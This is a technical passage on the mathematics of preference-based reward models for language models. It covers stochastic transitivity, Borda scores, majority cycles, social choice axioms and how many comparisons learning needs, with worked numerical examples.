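The Borda scores of an SST matrix follow the majority ranking, because when a majority prefers one item to another, each entry in the preferred item's row is at least as large as the matching entry in the other's. So under SST, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items as the majorities do, even though its probabilities may be wrong.

The true probabilities can come from a different link, or from none. No score-difference model reproduces the probabilities for the four cars from Shah and colleagues, but a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the cars correctly. With p_23 at 0.7, the cars' expected numbers of wins are 2.63, 1.95, 1.05 and 0.38.

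The guarantee does not require all pairs to be equally common. Developers often sample both answers from a language model, which produces some answers more often than others. If the two draws are independent and answer j has probability μ_j, the condition at the minimum becomes

Σ_j μ_j σ(r_k − r_j) = Σ_j μ_j p_kj,

where the sums now include k itself. The right-hand side is the probability that answer k beats a random answer from the model, with a draw of k itself counted as half a win. As before, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r_k for every answer, so the rewards follow these weighted Borda scores. Under SST, the winner's row is at least as large in every column, so no choice of weights can reverse the order.

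The converse also holds when there are no ties. If the matrix is not SST, then some i beats some j but does worse than j against a third answer k. If the language model produces k often enough, j gets the higher reward. So the fitted order matches the majorities for every such distribution of answers exactly when the matrix is SST.

*Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) says that many ranking methods rely on the same property of the row sums. It also questions whether SST holds in much real data, such as sports results. Under SST, a weak player is at most as likely to beat a strong player as to beat any player ranked between them, so upsets have to be rare.

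### Fitted orders without strong transitivity

Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) holds, and A is the Condorcet winner. But A has 1.10 expected wins, B has 1.40 and C has 0.50, so B gets the highest reward. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 0.89 for A and 1.33 for B, which give A a probability of only 0.39 of beating B. A chat model trained to maximize this reward would always give answer B, although annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time.

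B ranks first because it beats C by wide margins, so the result depends on how often C appears. If both answers in each pair are independent draws from a language model, A gets a higher reward than B only if C makes up less than one ninth of the answers. Adding near-copies of C can therefore move B ahead of A without changing anyone's preference between A and B. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects among the weaknesses that reward models share with the Borda rule.

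With equal sampling, a Condorcet winner never has the lowest reward, because its Borda score is above one half and the average over all items is exactly one half. It can still come second to last, as A does here.

If A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.7, every item has one expected win, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts one half for every pair. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.611 nats, which is 0.082 lower. Equal rewards do not train the chat model to favor any of the three answers. In a less symmetric cycle, the Borda scores usually differ, so the fitted rewards rank the answers even though the preferences are cyclic.

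The excess loss says little about whether the ranking is right, or whether there is a cycle:

| Preference matrix, all pairs sampled equally | Excess loss per comparison | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, p_AC = 0.8 (SST) | 0.007 nats | matches the majorities |
| A beats B and C at 0.55, B beats C at 0.95 (MST) | 0.070 nats | B above A |
| Cycle with every step at 0.7 | 0.082 nats | all equal |
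| Cycle with every step at 0.51 | 0.0002 nats | all equal |

The transitive matrix in the second row has almost as much excess loss as the 0.7 cycle, and a weak cycle has almost none. A developer could not tell from the excess loss alone whether the preferences in the data were cyclic or transitive.

### Uneven sampling and shared features

The order guarantee can fail under SST if the sampling favors particular pairs. Let A, B, C and D be ranked in that order, with the better item winning every pair with probability 0.7, and suppose annotators compare only A with D, D with C, and C with B. These pairs form no loop, so the model can fit them exactly. A win probability of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, so if D has a reward of zero, A and C both get 0.85 and B gets 1.69. The fit puts B above A and predicts that B beats A 70% of the time, although A beats B 70% of the time.

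A is compared only with the weakest item and B only with a stronger one, so the same win rate gives B a higher reward. The excess loss on the sampled pairs is zero, so the mistake can't be detected from the training data. B stays ahead until each of the three missing pairs gets about a fifth as many comparisons as each pair in the chain, so adding only a few may not correct the mistake. Independent draws avoid this problem because they give every answer the same distribution of opponents, but other ways of choosing pairs can cause it again.

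Rewards that depend on shared features complicate the fit further, because the model cannot adjust each answer's reward separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features, as when developers freeze a language model and train only a final linear layer. They consider two requirements from social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the features can represent it. Pareto optimality requires the fit to rank a above b if every annotator prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of convex losses including the Bradley-Terry loss, the fit that minimizes the loss can violate both requirements, even if annotators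 compare all pairs equally often.

The proof starts from three answers, a, b and c, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If 70% of annotators rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them in reverse, then a is preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, each with probability 0.7, and the best fit spaces the three rewards equally. With weights θ_1 and θ_2, a's reward exceeds b's by θ_1, and b's exceeds c's by θ_1 + θ_2. Equal spacing therefore makes θ_2 zero, so the fitted reward does not depend on the second feature.

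Annotators may still agree about the second feature. Suppose the 70% give the two features weights of 1 and 0.5, and the 30% give them weights of −1 and 0.5, which is consistent with their rankings of a, b and c. Now add answers d and e, where e has 0.1 more of the first feature than d and 0.4 less of the second. Everyone prefers d to e, but the fitted reward is higher for e. The comparisons involving d and e raise θ_2 slightly, but their effect becomes negligible if the data contain enough near-copies of a, b and c.

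The same problem can occur when the matrix is SST, as a small change to the example shows. If the 30% weight the features (−1, −0.5), they disagree with the majority on every pair, so the majority's choice wins each pair with probability 0.7 and the matrix is SST. The fit still ranks e above d. The order guarantee therefore applies only when the model can set each answer's reward freely. A large reward model that learns its own features comes closer to this than a single linear layer, but how close is an empirical question.

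### Splitting the loss between features and disagreement

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss into a part due to its features and a part due to the scalar reward. Let p̃_ij be the average preference probability over all pairs of answers that the features cannot distinguish from the pair i, j. The extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

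D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The excess loss then equals the average of D(p_ij‖p̃_ij) plus the average of D(p̃_ij‖σ(r_i − r_j)). Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The split is exact because the model must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so the fit of the rewards depends only on the average probability p̃ over those pairs.

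In the example of a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, features that merge y_1 and y_3 make every p̃ equal to 1/2. Equal rewards then fit p̃ perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of two different answers. Features that separate all three answers reduce the embedding loss to zero but raise the agreement cost to 0.057, so the total loss stays the same.

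Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. The lowest achievable sum of the two cannot rise, however, if the richer features keep every distinction that the poorer ones made, because any reward that was possible before is still possible.

The cycle sum C also gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. Reward differences sum to zero around a loop, so the model's errors in the three log-odds must add up to C, and their squares to at least C²/3. The bound is one eighteenth of the average of κC² over randomly drawn triples, where κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. For the 0.7 cycle, the bound is 0.025 nats per comparison of different answers, about a third of the actual excess of 0.082. Like the cycle sum, the bound can be nonzero without a majority cycle.

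Another version of the bound counts only majority cycles in which every step exceeds one half by a chosen margin. Its value depends on the margin and on how often such cycles occur. Dong and colleagues add twice the mean squared difference between p and p̃, which is a lower bound on the embedding loss. As the features become richer, that difference cannot grow, and the guaranteed minimum frequency of cycles cannot shrink. But opposite trends in two lower bounds do not show that the total loss is lowest at an intermediate level of richness.

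These bounds cover only rewards whose prediction for each pair is no more lopsided than p̃. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but the best fit can violate it. In the running example with p_AC = 0.8, the fit predicts 0.85 for A over C, so their proof does not cover it. (The bound happens to hold there anyway.)

In the experiments, Dong and colleagues varied the number of feature dimensions and measured both parts of the loss. They used synthetic preferences and three real datasets:

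- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which they converted into comparisons.
- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers in conversations of several turns.

For the real data, they computed features with pretrained sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They then grouped items with the same features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent. In their plots, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the dimension grows, and the total is often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

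If each set of features refines the previous one, as the theory assumes and the synthetic experiment ensures, the best possible scores cannot produce the intermediate minimum. It must then come from how the scores were fitted, for instance from stopping gradient descent too early. It is not evidence of overfitting either, because the loss was measured on the full dataset rather than on held-out comparisons.

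Any departure from Bradley-Terry adds to the loss in agreement, so the rise in that loss is not evidence of majority cycles either. Cycles do exist in the synthetic data, where Dong and colleagues built a cyclic component into the annotators' utilities. They also ran the experiments for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In those experiments, they kept the chat model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so the results do not show what DPO training would do with different features.

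Training the features and rewards together does not necessarily reduce either part of the loss. Dong and colleagues study a process that repeatedly refits the model and then makes high-reward answers more common in the data. They show that this process can settle only when all remaining answers have the same reward. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

### The dispute over majority rule

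Ge and colleagues also object to reward fitting on principle. They argue that maximum likelihood makes sense if annotators are all making noisy estimates of the same truth, but that when people disagree because they have different values, it is better to judge a method by whether it treats those preferences acceptably. The Borda result is a problem by that standard, because the Borda rule can overrule a majority. The objection applies only where the pooled matrix violates SST, the sampling is uneven or the features constrain the rewards, since otherwise the Borda order is the majority order.

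Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats both other colors by three votes to two, but all five people prefer red to green. Red therefore has the highest Borda score, with seven wins to blue's six, and a Bradley-Terry fit predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time.

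Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since most of the group put blue first. But red has some merit, because two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the Borda rule as favoring such consensus options and suggests that this may be one reason chat models can seem like a safe average. Theorems about fitting can't settle whether red is the wrong answer, because that depends on whether a narrow majority should outweigh broad acceptability.

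Xiao and colleagues accept the Borda result but argue that reward fitting usually respects majorities in practice. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair, so every recorded preference probability is 0 or 1 and an answer's Borda total is the number of opponents it beats. Ranking by this number is the Copeland rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first and returns the majority ranking if there is one. They conclude that reward fitting does the same.

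However, the theorem concerns the recorded labels, so a "majority" is one person's answer. In the example where A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each and B beats C with probability 0.95, suppose each pair gets one independent label. A then wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time. The labels form a cycle 25% of the time, and C wins the remaining 2%. A method that follows the recorded labels would therefore put B first more often than A, although A is the population's Condorcet winner.

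It is also unclear whether the assumption describes the data that Xiao and colleagues have in mind. They quote OpenAI's account of its training data, in which each labeler received four to nine answers to rank and every pair became a comparison. They say they know of no requirement that labelers give a strict ranking. But if one person does rank the whole list, the comparisons cannot form a cycle, and the fit reproduces that person's ranking rather than a majority's.

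The proof also has a technical gap when an answer wins all its recorded comparisons, because raising its reward always lowers the loss and there is no finite optimum. This happens whenever the labels contain a Condorcet winner, which is the case the theorem is meant to cover. A small penalty on squared rewards would fix the proof. It adds a term that increases with r_k to each item's condition, so the rewards still follow the number of recorded wins.

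In practice, a reward model shares its weights across prompts, so it probably cannot reproduce every label separately. To the extent that it averages labels over similar prompts, it fits something closer to the pooled probabilities, and the Borda result applies again.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of developers paying for only one label per pair. For data with several labels per pair, they propose keeping only the majority's choice and fitting the reward to that. With freely adjustable rewards, this implements the Copeland rule for the actual majorities and would rank A above B in the example. The method requires more labeling and treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

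With linear features, even this change is not enough. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that depends only on majority preferences sometimes violates Pareto optimality. They construct a more complicated rule that satisfies both their requirements. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can also satisfy both.

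## Theorems on how consistent people produce cycles

A pooled matrix can contain a majority cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. The first and last groups prefer A to B, the first two prefer B to C, and the last two prefer C to A, so each of these three preferences has probability 2/3 in the pooled matrix. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace it to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

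Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over a population of rankings therefore gives

1 ≤ p_AB + p_BC + p_CA ≤ 2.

So 2/3 is the highest probability that all three steps of such a cycle can share. For three items, any probabilities that satisfy the inequality can come from some population of rankings. The cycle with every step at 0.7 has a sum of 2.1, so disagreement among consistent people cannot produce it. Disagreement also cannot make the running example cyclic, because with p_AB = 0.8 and p_BC = 0.7, the sum stays within 2 only if p_AC is at least 0.5.

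Different populations can produce the same matrix, as Kim and colleagues point out. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. B is the first choice of half the people in the second population, but of nobody in the first.

### Any pattern of majorities can arise

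David McGarvey proved in 1953 that consistent people can produce any pattern of majorities. His construction starts with any choice of winner for each pair of items. For each pair in which i should beat j, it adds two people. The first ranks i first, j second and the other items below them in some order. The second ranks the other items first, in the reverse order, followed by i and then j. Both prefer i to j, but they disagree about every other pair, so their other votes cancel.

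McGarvey's construction uses n(n − 1) people for n items, and every majority leads by only two votes. The vote is 4 to 2 with three items and 46 to 44 with ten. The theorem therefore shows that any pattern of majority winners is possible, but not that any set of choice probabilities is.

Later constructions need fewer people. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns reduced the number to n + 2 in 1959, and Erdős and Moser then showed that a number of order n/log n is enough, the best possible rate. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three people can produce every pattern on up to seven items, but not every pattern on eight. Five people can produce every pattern on up to twelve items, but not every pattern on 22. Annotators usually compare only a few answers to each prompt, so a very small panel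 could produce any pattern among them.

The majorities in these patterns can be well above half. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan cite a result of Shepardson and Tovey that, for every cyclic pattern on up to seven items, some population gives every majority at least 2/3 of the votes. With eight items, this fails for 96 patterns, and the largest share that a population can guarantee every majority in them is 13/20.

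McGarvey's theorem has a counterpart for people whose own choices may form cycles. In *What majority decisions are possible*, people can have any choice pattern from a given class, provided the class contains every relabeling of each of its members. Every pattern of majorities is then possible as long as at least one member of the class has an item that does not win exactly half its comparisons. Otherwise, every item has a Borda score of one half, so there can be no Condorcet winner. Apart from this case, a clean ranking among the majorities is no evidence that the individuals are consistent.

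### Two groups are enough

Condorcet's example uses three groups, each with a fixed ranking. Two such groups cannot produce a cycle, because the larger group's ranking decides every pair. But if people choose with some randomness, two groups can produce one, even when each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Suppose 60% of people assign A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the other 40% assign them 8, 4 and 0.

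| Comparison | The 60% group | The 40% group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.554 |
| B over C | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.554 |
| C over A | 0.881 | 0.0003 | 0.529 |

The two groups have opposite rankings. The larger group is fairly indecisive between neighboring items, so the smaller group, which is nearly certain, wins those pairs. Between A and C, both groups' utility gaps double. The larger group becomes nearly as decisive as the smaller one, whose probability was already close to 1 and can hardly rise, so the larger group wins because it has more people.

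With these utilities, the majority preferences form a cycle when the first group makes up between 56.8% and 67.6% of the population. Below that range the majorities rank A, B, C, and above it they rank C, B, A. At 60%, the Borda scores are 0.513 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.487 for C, so a Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled pairs would rank A first, although 60% of people like A least.

Two groups of equal size cannot produce a cycle if they share a link function. Let their utilities be u and v, so that

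p_ij = ½F(u_i − u_j) + ½F(v_i − v_j).

Since one of the two items must win, F(−t) = 1 − F(t). If i beats j, then F(u_i − u_j) > 1 − F(v_i − v_j) = F(v_j − v_i). Because F is increasing, u_i − u_j > v_j − v_i, so u_i + v_i > u_j + v_j. The majority winner therefore always has the larger total utility, so majorities cannot form a cycle, because the total would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value.

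The proof rules out cycles but not violations of the stricter conditions. If the two groups in the table were the same size, A would beat B and B would beat C with probability 0.625 each, but A would beat C with probability 0.559. The majorities would follow the totals of 8, 5 and 2, but the matrix would violate even moderate stochastic transitivity (MST).

The common link is also necessary. Suppose half the people follow Thurstone's Case V with A, B and C one unit apart in that order, scaled so that the link is the standard normal distribution function. The other half follow Bradley-Terry with the opposite ranking and gaps of 1.77. Then B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.507 each, but A beats C with probability 0.503. With margins this small, the cycle would be very hard to detect in data.

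### Cycles within one person

The same arithmetic applies to an individual. Suppose an annotator judges 60% of comparisons by clarity, on which A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, and the other 40% by accuracy, on which they score 8, 4 and 0. If the annotator follows Bradley-Terry on whichever attribute they are using, the choice probabilities are the same as those in the table. Chawla and colleagues use this kind of mixture to describe language models, whose repeated choices may combine several consistent orderings.

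A person can also produce a cycle without any randomness, by weighing attributes differently from pair to pair. Shah and colleagues describe a car buyer who chooses by fuel economy when two cars differ by at least 10 kilometers per liter, and by comfort otherwise. Suppose three cars travel 20, 14 and 8 kilometers per liter, and comfort rises as fuel economy falls. The buyer prefers the second car to the first and the third to the second, both for comfort, but prefers the first to the third for fuel economy. Fixed weights would prevent this cycle, because each car would have a single score, the weighted sum of its attributes.

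If the buyer is certain of each choice, all three steps have probability 1 and their sum is 3. For any population of rankings, the sum is at most 2. So if the true probabilities around a loop of three add up to more than 2, disagreement between consistent people cannot fully explain them.

### Which random utility models imply strong transitivity

Thurstone's model is a random utility model, in which each item's utility fluctuates and a person picks the item whose utility is higher at that moment. Chawla and colleagues use the term only for models in which each utility is a fixed score plus independent, identically distributed noise, and they note that all such models satisfy SST. Economists often use the term more broadly, for any joint distribution of utilities, and some of these models violate SST.

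Let item i have utility s_i + ε_i, where ε_i is noise. Item i beats item j when ε_j − ε_i is less than s_i − s_j. If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the difference ε_j − ε_i has the same distribution for every pair. Its distribution function is then a common link, so this is a score-difference model and SST follows. SST holds whenever the differences share a distribution, so it also holds in the version of Thurstone's model where the noise has equal variances and is equally correlated across all pairs.

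Independence alone guarantees very little. Let A's utility be 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. Each has an average of 5, yet A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. This is a majority cycle at 0.556 per step. (Mathematicians know such examples as nontransitive dice.)

| Assumption about the noise | What follows |
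|---|---|
| Independent and identically distributed | SST |
| Same distribution of the difference for every pair | SST |
| Jointly normal with mean zero, any variances and correlations | MST, but SST can fail |
| Difference symmetric around zero for every pair | no majority cycle |
| Independent, but with different distributions | majority cycles are possible |
| Any joint distribution | majority cycles are possible, up to 2/3 per step for three items |

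The fourth row holds because, under its conditions, an item can win more than half the time only if it has the higher score. The last row covers Condorcet's profile because drawing a set of utilities amounts to drawing a ranking.

Chawla and colleagues list correlated noise, multiple attributes and aggregation among the explanations for apparent intransitivity. Correlated normal noise, as in Thurstone's general model, can explain violations of SST but not a majority cycle. A failure of SST therefore rules out a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise, but not one with correlated noise.

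### How often random rankings produce a cycle

Social choice theorists often estimate the frequency of cycles by drawing each person's ranking uniformly at random, an assumption called impartial culture. For three people and three items, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle needs at least two votes for each of its three steps, or six in all, and each person's ranking can agree with at most two steps. Each person must therefore disagree with a different step, as in Condorcet's profile. The three rankings can be assigned to the three people in six ways, and the cycle can run in two directions, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, a probability of 1/18, or 5.6%.

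For large numbers of people, the central limit theorem gives the probability of a majority cycle. A person's answers to any two of the questions "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?" have a correlation of −1/3, because no ranking allows a yes to all three. The vote margins approach a normal distribution with the same correlations, and the probability that all three are positive approaches 1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(4π), or 0.0439. A cycle in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the total probability is about 8.8%, compared with 25% if the three majorities were independent coin tosses.

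Under impartial culture, every true probability is exactly one half, so the cycles behind the 8.8% limit come from chance differences in vote share. These differences shrink as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters, a majority is typically within about half a percentage point of a tie.

Liu and colleagues also drew the population shares of the six rankings uniformly from all possible combinations, an assumption under which the majorities need not be slim. About 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

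A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. In simulations with 25 voters under impartial culture, there was no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of elections with three candidates, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

### Cycles as the number of responses grows

Liu and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of labelers (at least three) rank a set of responses, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture, the probability of no cycle falls at least exponentially with the number of responses.

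The proof splits the n responses into separate groups of three and ignores every other triple. Under impartial culture, the way people rank one group is independent of how they rank the next. With three labelers, each group has a 17/18 chance of being free of a cycle, so the chance that all of them are is (17/18)^(n/3), with n/3 rounded down. Some cycle therefore exists with probability at least 44% for 30 responses, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. (Four labelers need groups of four responses, since a cycle of three would require nine votes and they can supply only eight.)

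Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to what they call the Luce model. Each response has a weight that is the same for every labeler. Each labeler independently ranks the responses by drawing the top one with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing the next in the same way from those that remain, until all are ranked. The weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds, and the rate at which a cycle becomes certain depends on those bounds and on the number of labelers.

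For five labelers and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, the bound in the proof guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only once there are about 17 million responses. Cycles probably become common with far fewer responses, since the bound assumes the worst case at each step, but the theorem does not give that number.

More seriously, the population in the Luce model has no cycles, whatever the weights. Liu and colleagues show that one can generate the same rankings by giving each response i an exponentially distributed waiting time, with its weight λ_i as the rate, and ranking the responses from shortest time to longest. Response i then comes before response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ_i, so a scalar reward model could represent the population's preferences exactly.

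The theorem's cycles therefore occur in the votes of a small panel. Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The population prefers the first to the second and the second to the third with probability 2/3 each, and the first to the third with probability 0.8. Three labelers drawn from this population produce a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 labelers the chance is below 0.1%, and it keeps falling as the panel grows.

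Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences. This follows if those preferences are the majority votes of a fixed panel of labelers. If they are instead the preferences of the population the labelers come from, a reward model can succeed, as it does under the Luce model. They leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and responses grow together.

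They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With m labelers and n responses, its probability is of order n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers and n^(−2/3) for five. In 2022, Lisa Sauermann had found the same rate for odd numbers of labelers under impartial culture.

With three labelers, a response is the Condorcet winner if no rival is above it in two of the three rankings. Suppose a fraction q of the rivals is above it in each ranking. About nq² of them are above it in any two given rankings, so it is likely to win only if q is at most about 1/√n. The chance that a given response is that close to the top in all three rankings is about n^(−3/2). There are n responses, so the chance that one of them is the Condorcet winner is about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

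The result holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds. It also holds if a minority of labelers, such as one in five, have arbitrary rankings. When there is no Condorcet winner, training methods that look for a Nash equilibrium must mix several responses. But this result also assumes a fixed panel. If we add labelers while keeping the responses fixed, the response with the largest weight becomes the Condorcet winner with probability approaching 1.

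### From some cycle to a typical triple

With three labelers under impartial culture, 1/18 of all triples are cyclic on average, whatever the number of responses. For 100 responses, that is about 9,000 cyclic triples and 153,000 others. As the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 because there are more triples. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of capturing a preference, a single cycle counts as a failure. A developer would also want to know how many pairs the reward gets wrong, and by what margins.

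Real responses are also unlikely to behave like items in the Luce model, where a labeler's ranking of one group of three is independent of their ranking of the next. Someone who prefers short answers in one comparison will probably prefer them in others, and such structure can prevent cycles. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal on either side. Then nobody ranks the middle-length answer last among any three. If a majority prefers the shortest to the middle one, everyone in that majority ranks the three from shortest to longest, so the shortest also beats the longest and there is no cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers the longest to the middle one. Otherwise, the middle answer beats both others, and again there is no cycle. This result holds for any number of answers and any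 odd number of people, however much they disagree about the ideal length.

Most answers differ in more than one respect, so cycles are possible. Voting theorists simulate a similar situation by placing voters and candidates in a space of two or more dimensions and having each voter prefer the nearest candidate. In one set of simulations, with 201 voters and five candidates in two or four dimensions, cycles appeared in at most 2% of elections.

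Cycles are also rare in real elections with many voters:

| Data | Number of voters | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 883 three-candidate contests taken from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Three-candidate contests built from American National Election Studies surveys, 1970–2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| 189 ranked elections in the United States, 2004–2022 | public elections | one election |

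A summary of 37 earlier studies gives a higher figure, with 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. It includes small bodies such as committees and parliaments, and researchers are more likely to report an election with a cycle than one without. When cycles occur in public elections, the margins can be tiny. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, one of the three majorities in the cycle was 11,370 votes to 11,322.

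Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analyzed 10,354 nonpolitical polls and found that cycles were rarer in polls with more votes. They appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. We would expect this pattern if many of the cycles in small polls were sampling accidents, but small polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

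Annotation panels are usually smaller than any of these electorates, so their votes should show more cycles than the underlying preferences contain. Elections are a weaker guide to how often those underlying preferences are cyclic, because political candidates often line up roughly from left to right, which makes cycles less likely. Two chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, so finding out how often people's preferences between such answers are cyclic requires measurements on annotators.

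## Theorems on how many comparisons learning takes

One hundred answers have 4,950 separate preference probabilities, and estimating one of them with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 labels. Estimating the whole matrix pair by pair would therefore take about half a million labels. Assumptions about the matrix can reduce this number by letting the labels for one pair inform the estimates for others. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) reduces it a great deal. Moderate and weak stochastic transitivity (MST and WST) hardly reduce the number needed to estimate probabilities, although MST is enough to make it possible to find a best item with few labels. Cyclic matrices can also be learned from few labels if they have another kind of simple structure.

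### Estimating the whole matrix

Shah and colleagues study the case in which each pair of n items gets a single label. They measure an estimate by its mean squared error per entry and study the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve over a class of matrices.

If we assume nothing about the matrix, each label gives information only about its own pair. The rule with the smallest worst-case error is then to estimate a 0.75 probability of winning for whichever item won. Its expected squared error is 1/16 whatever the true probability is, so the typical error is 25 percentage points, and adding more items does not reduce it.

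Under SST, the minimax error lies between a constant times 1/n and a constant times log²(n)/n, so it shrinks toward zero as the number of items n grows. For Bradley-Terry and similar models with a known link, it is of order 1/n. SST is a much wider class (some SST matrices are far from every score-difference model), but its minimax error is larger by at most a factor of order log²(n).

The lower bound comes from matrices in which the better item always wins, except against the item ranked just below it. The probabilities for these n − 1 neighboring pairs can take any values from 1/2 to 1 without violating SST. Each pair has only one label, so it contributes a fixed amount of error. Averaging over the n² entries gives an error of order 1/n.

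Shah and colleagues prove the upper bound using least squares. Their estimator is the SST matrix closest to the labels across all possible orderings of the items. Once the ordering is fixed, the probabilities can only rise along each row and fall down each column. Most entries must then be close to their neighbors, so the fit can average many labels together. Choosing the ordering adds little error because the logarithm of the number of orderings is about n log n, while there are about n²/2 labels.

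If annotators compare each pair only with probability q, both bounds grow by a factor of 1/q. The number of comparisons needed for a given error therefore grows in proportion to n, up to logarithmic factors, even though the number of probabilities grows as n². These theorems concern large collections of items. With only four to nine answers to a prompt, there is little to average over, so a reward model has to share information between prompts. The theorems do not cover this sharing.

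### Why the weaker conditions do not help

Under moderate stochastic transitivity (MST), the minimax error stays above a fixed constant however many items there are. The same is true under weak stochastic transitivity (WST), because it allows every matrix that MST allows and more.

To see why, number the items from best to worst and suppose that the learner already knows this order. Let the better item win with probability 0.51 in every pair, except when the better item has an odd number and the worse one an even number, as with items 1 and 4. Those pairs can have any probability from 0.51 to 1. Now take any three items i, j and k in order. If j is odd, p_ij is 0.51, and if j is even, p_jk is 0.51. MST therefore requires only that p_ik be at least 0.51, so none of the free probabilities restricts another. With 100 items, 1,275 of the 4,950 pairs are free, and one label is all the evidence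 there is about each. (Shah and colleagues use 0.5 in place of 0.51, but with exact ties the triple condition would rule out the free values.)

This is a worst case, and preferences that violate SST may still have other structure that a method could use. Repeated labels also help for any matrix, since with k labels per pair, the expected squared error of each observed win rate is at most 1/(4k). Recovering the order of the items is a smaller task than estimating their win probabilities. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* proposes a ranking method for matrices that satisfy only WST.

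### Fast methods

Searching every ordering is impractical because even 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute the least-squares estimate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

Singular value thresholding is a faster alternative. It writes the table of labels as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Random noise spreads over many patterns, none larger than order √n, while an SST matrix is concentrated in a few large ones. The method subtracts 2.1√n from the size of each pattern and drops any pattern whose size would fall below zero. Shah and colleagues prove that its error is of order 1/√n for every SST matrix, which improves on Sourav Chatterjee's earlier bound of n^(−1/4). They also prove that no other threshold gives a better worst-case rate.

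The gap between 1/√n and log²(n)/n matters only for large n. If we ignore constants, log²(n)/n is larger than 1/√n for a few hundred items and becomes smaller at about n = 5,500.

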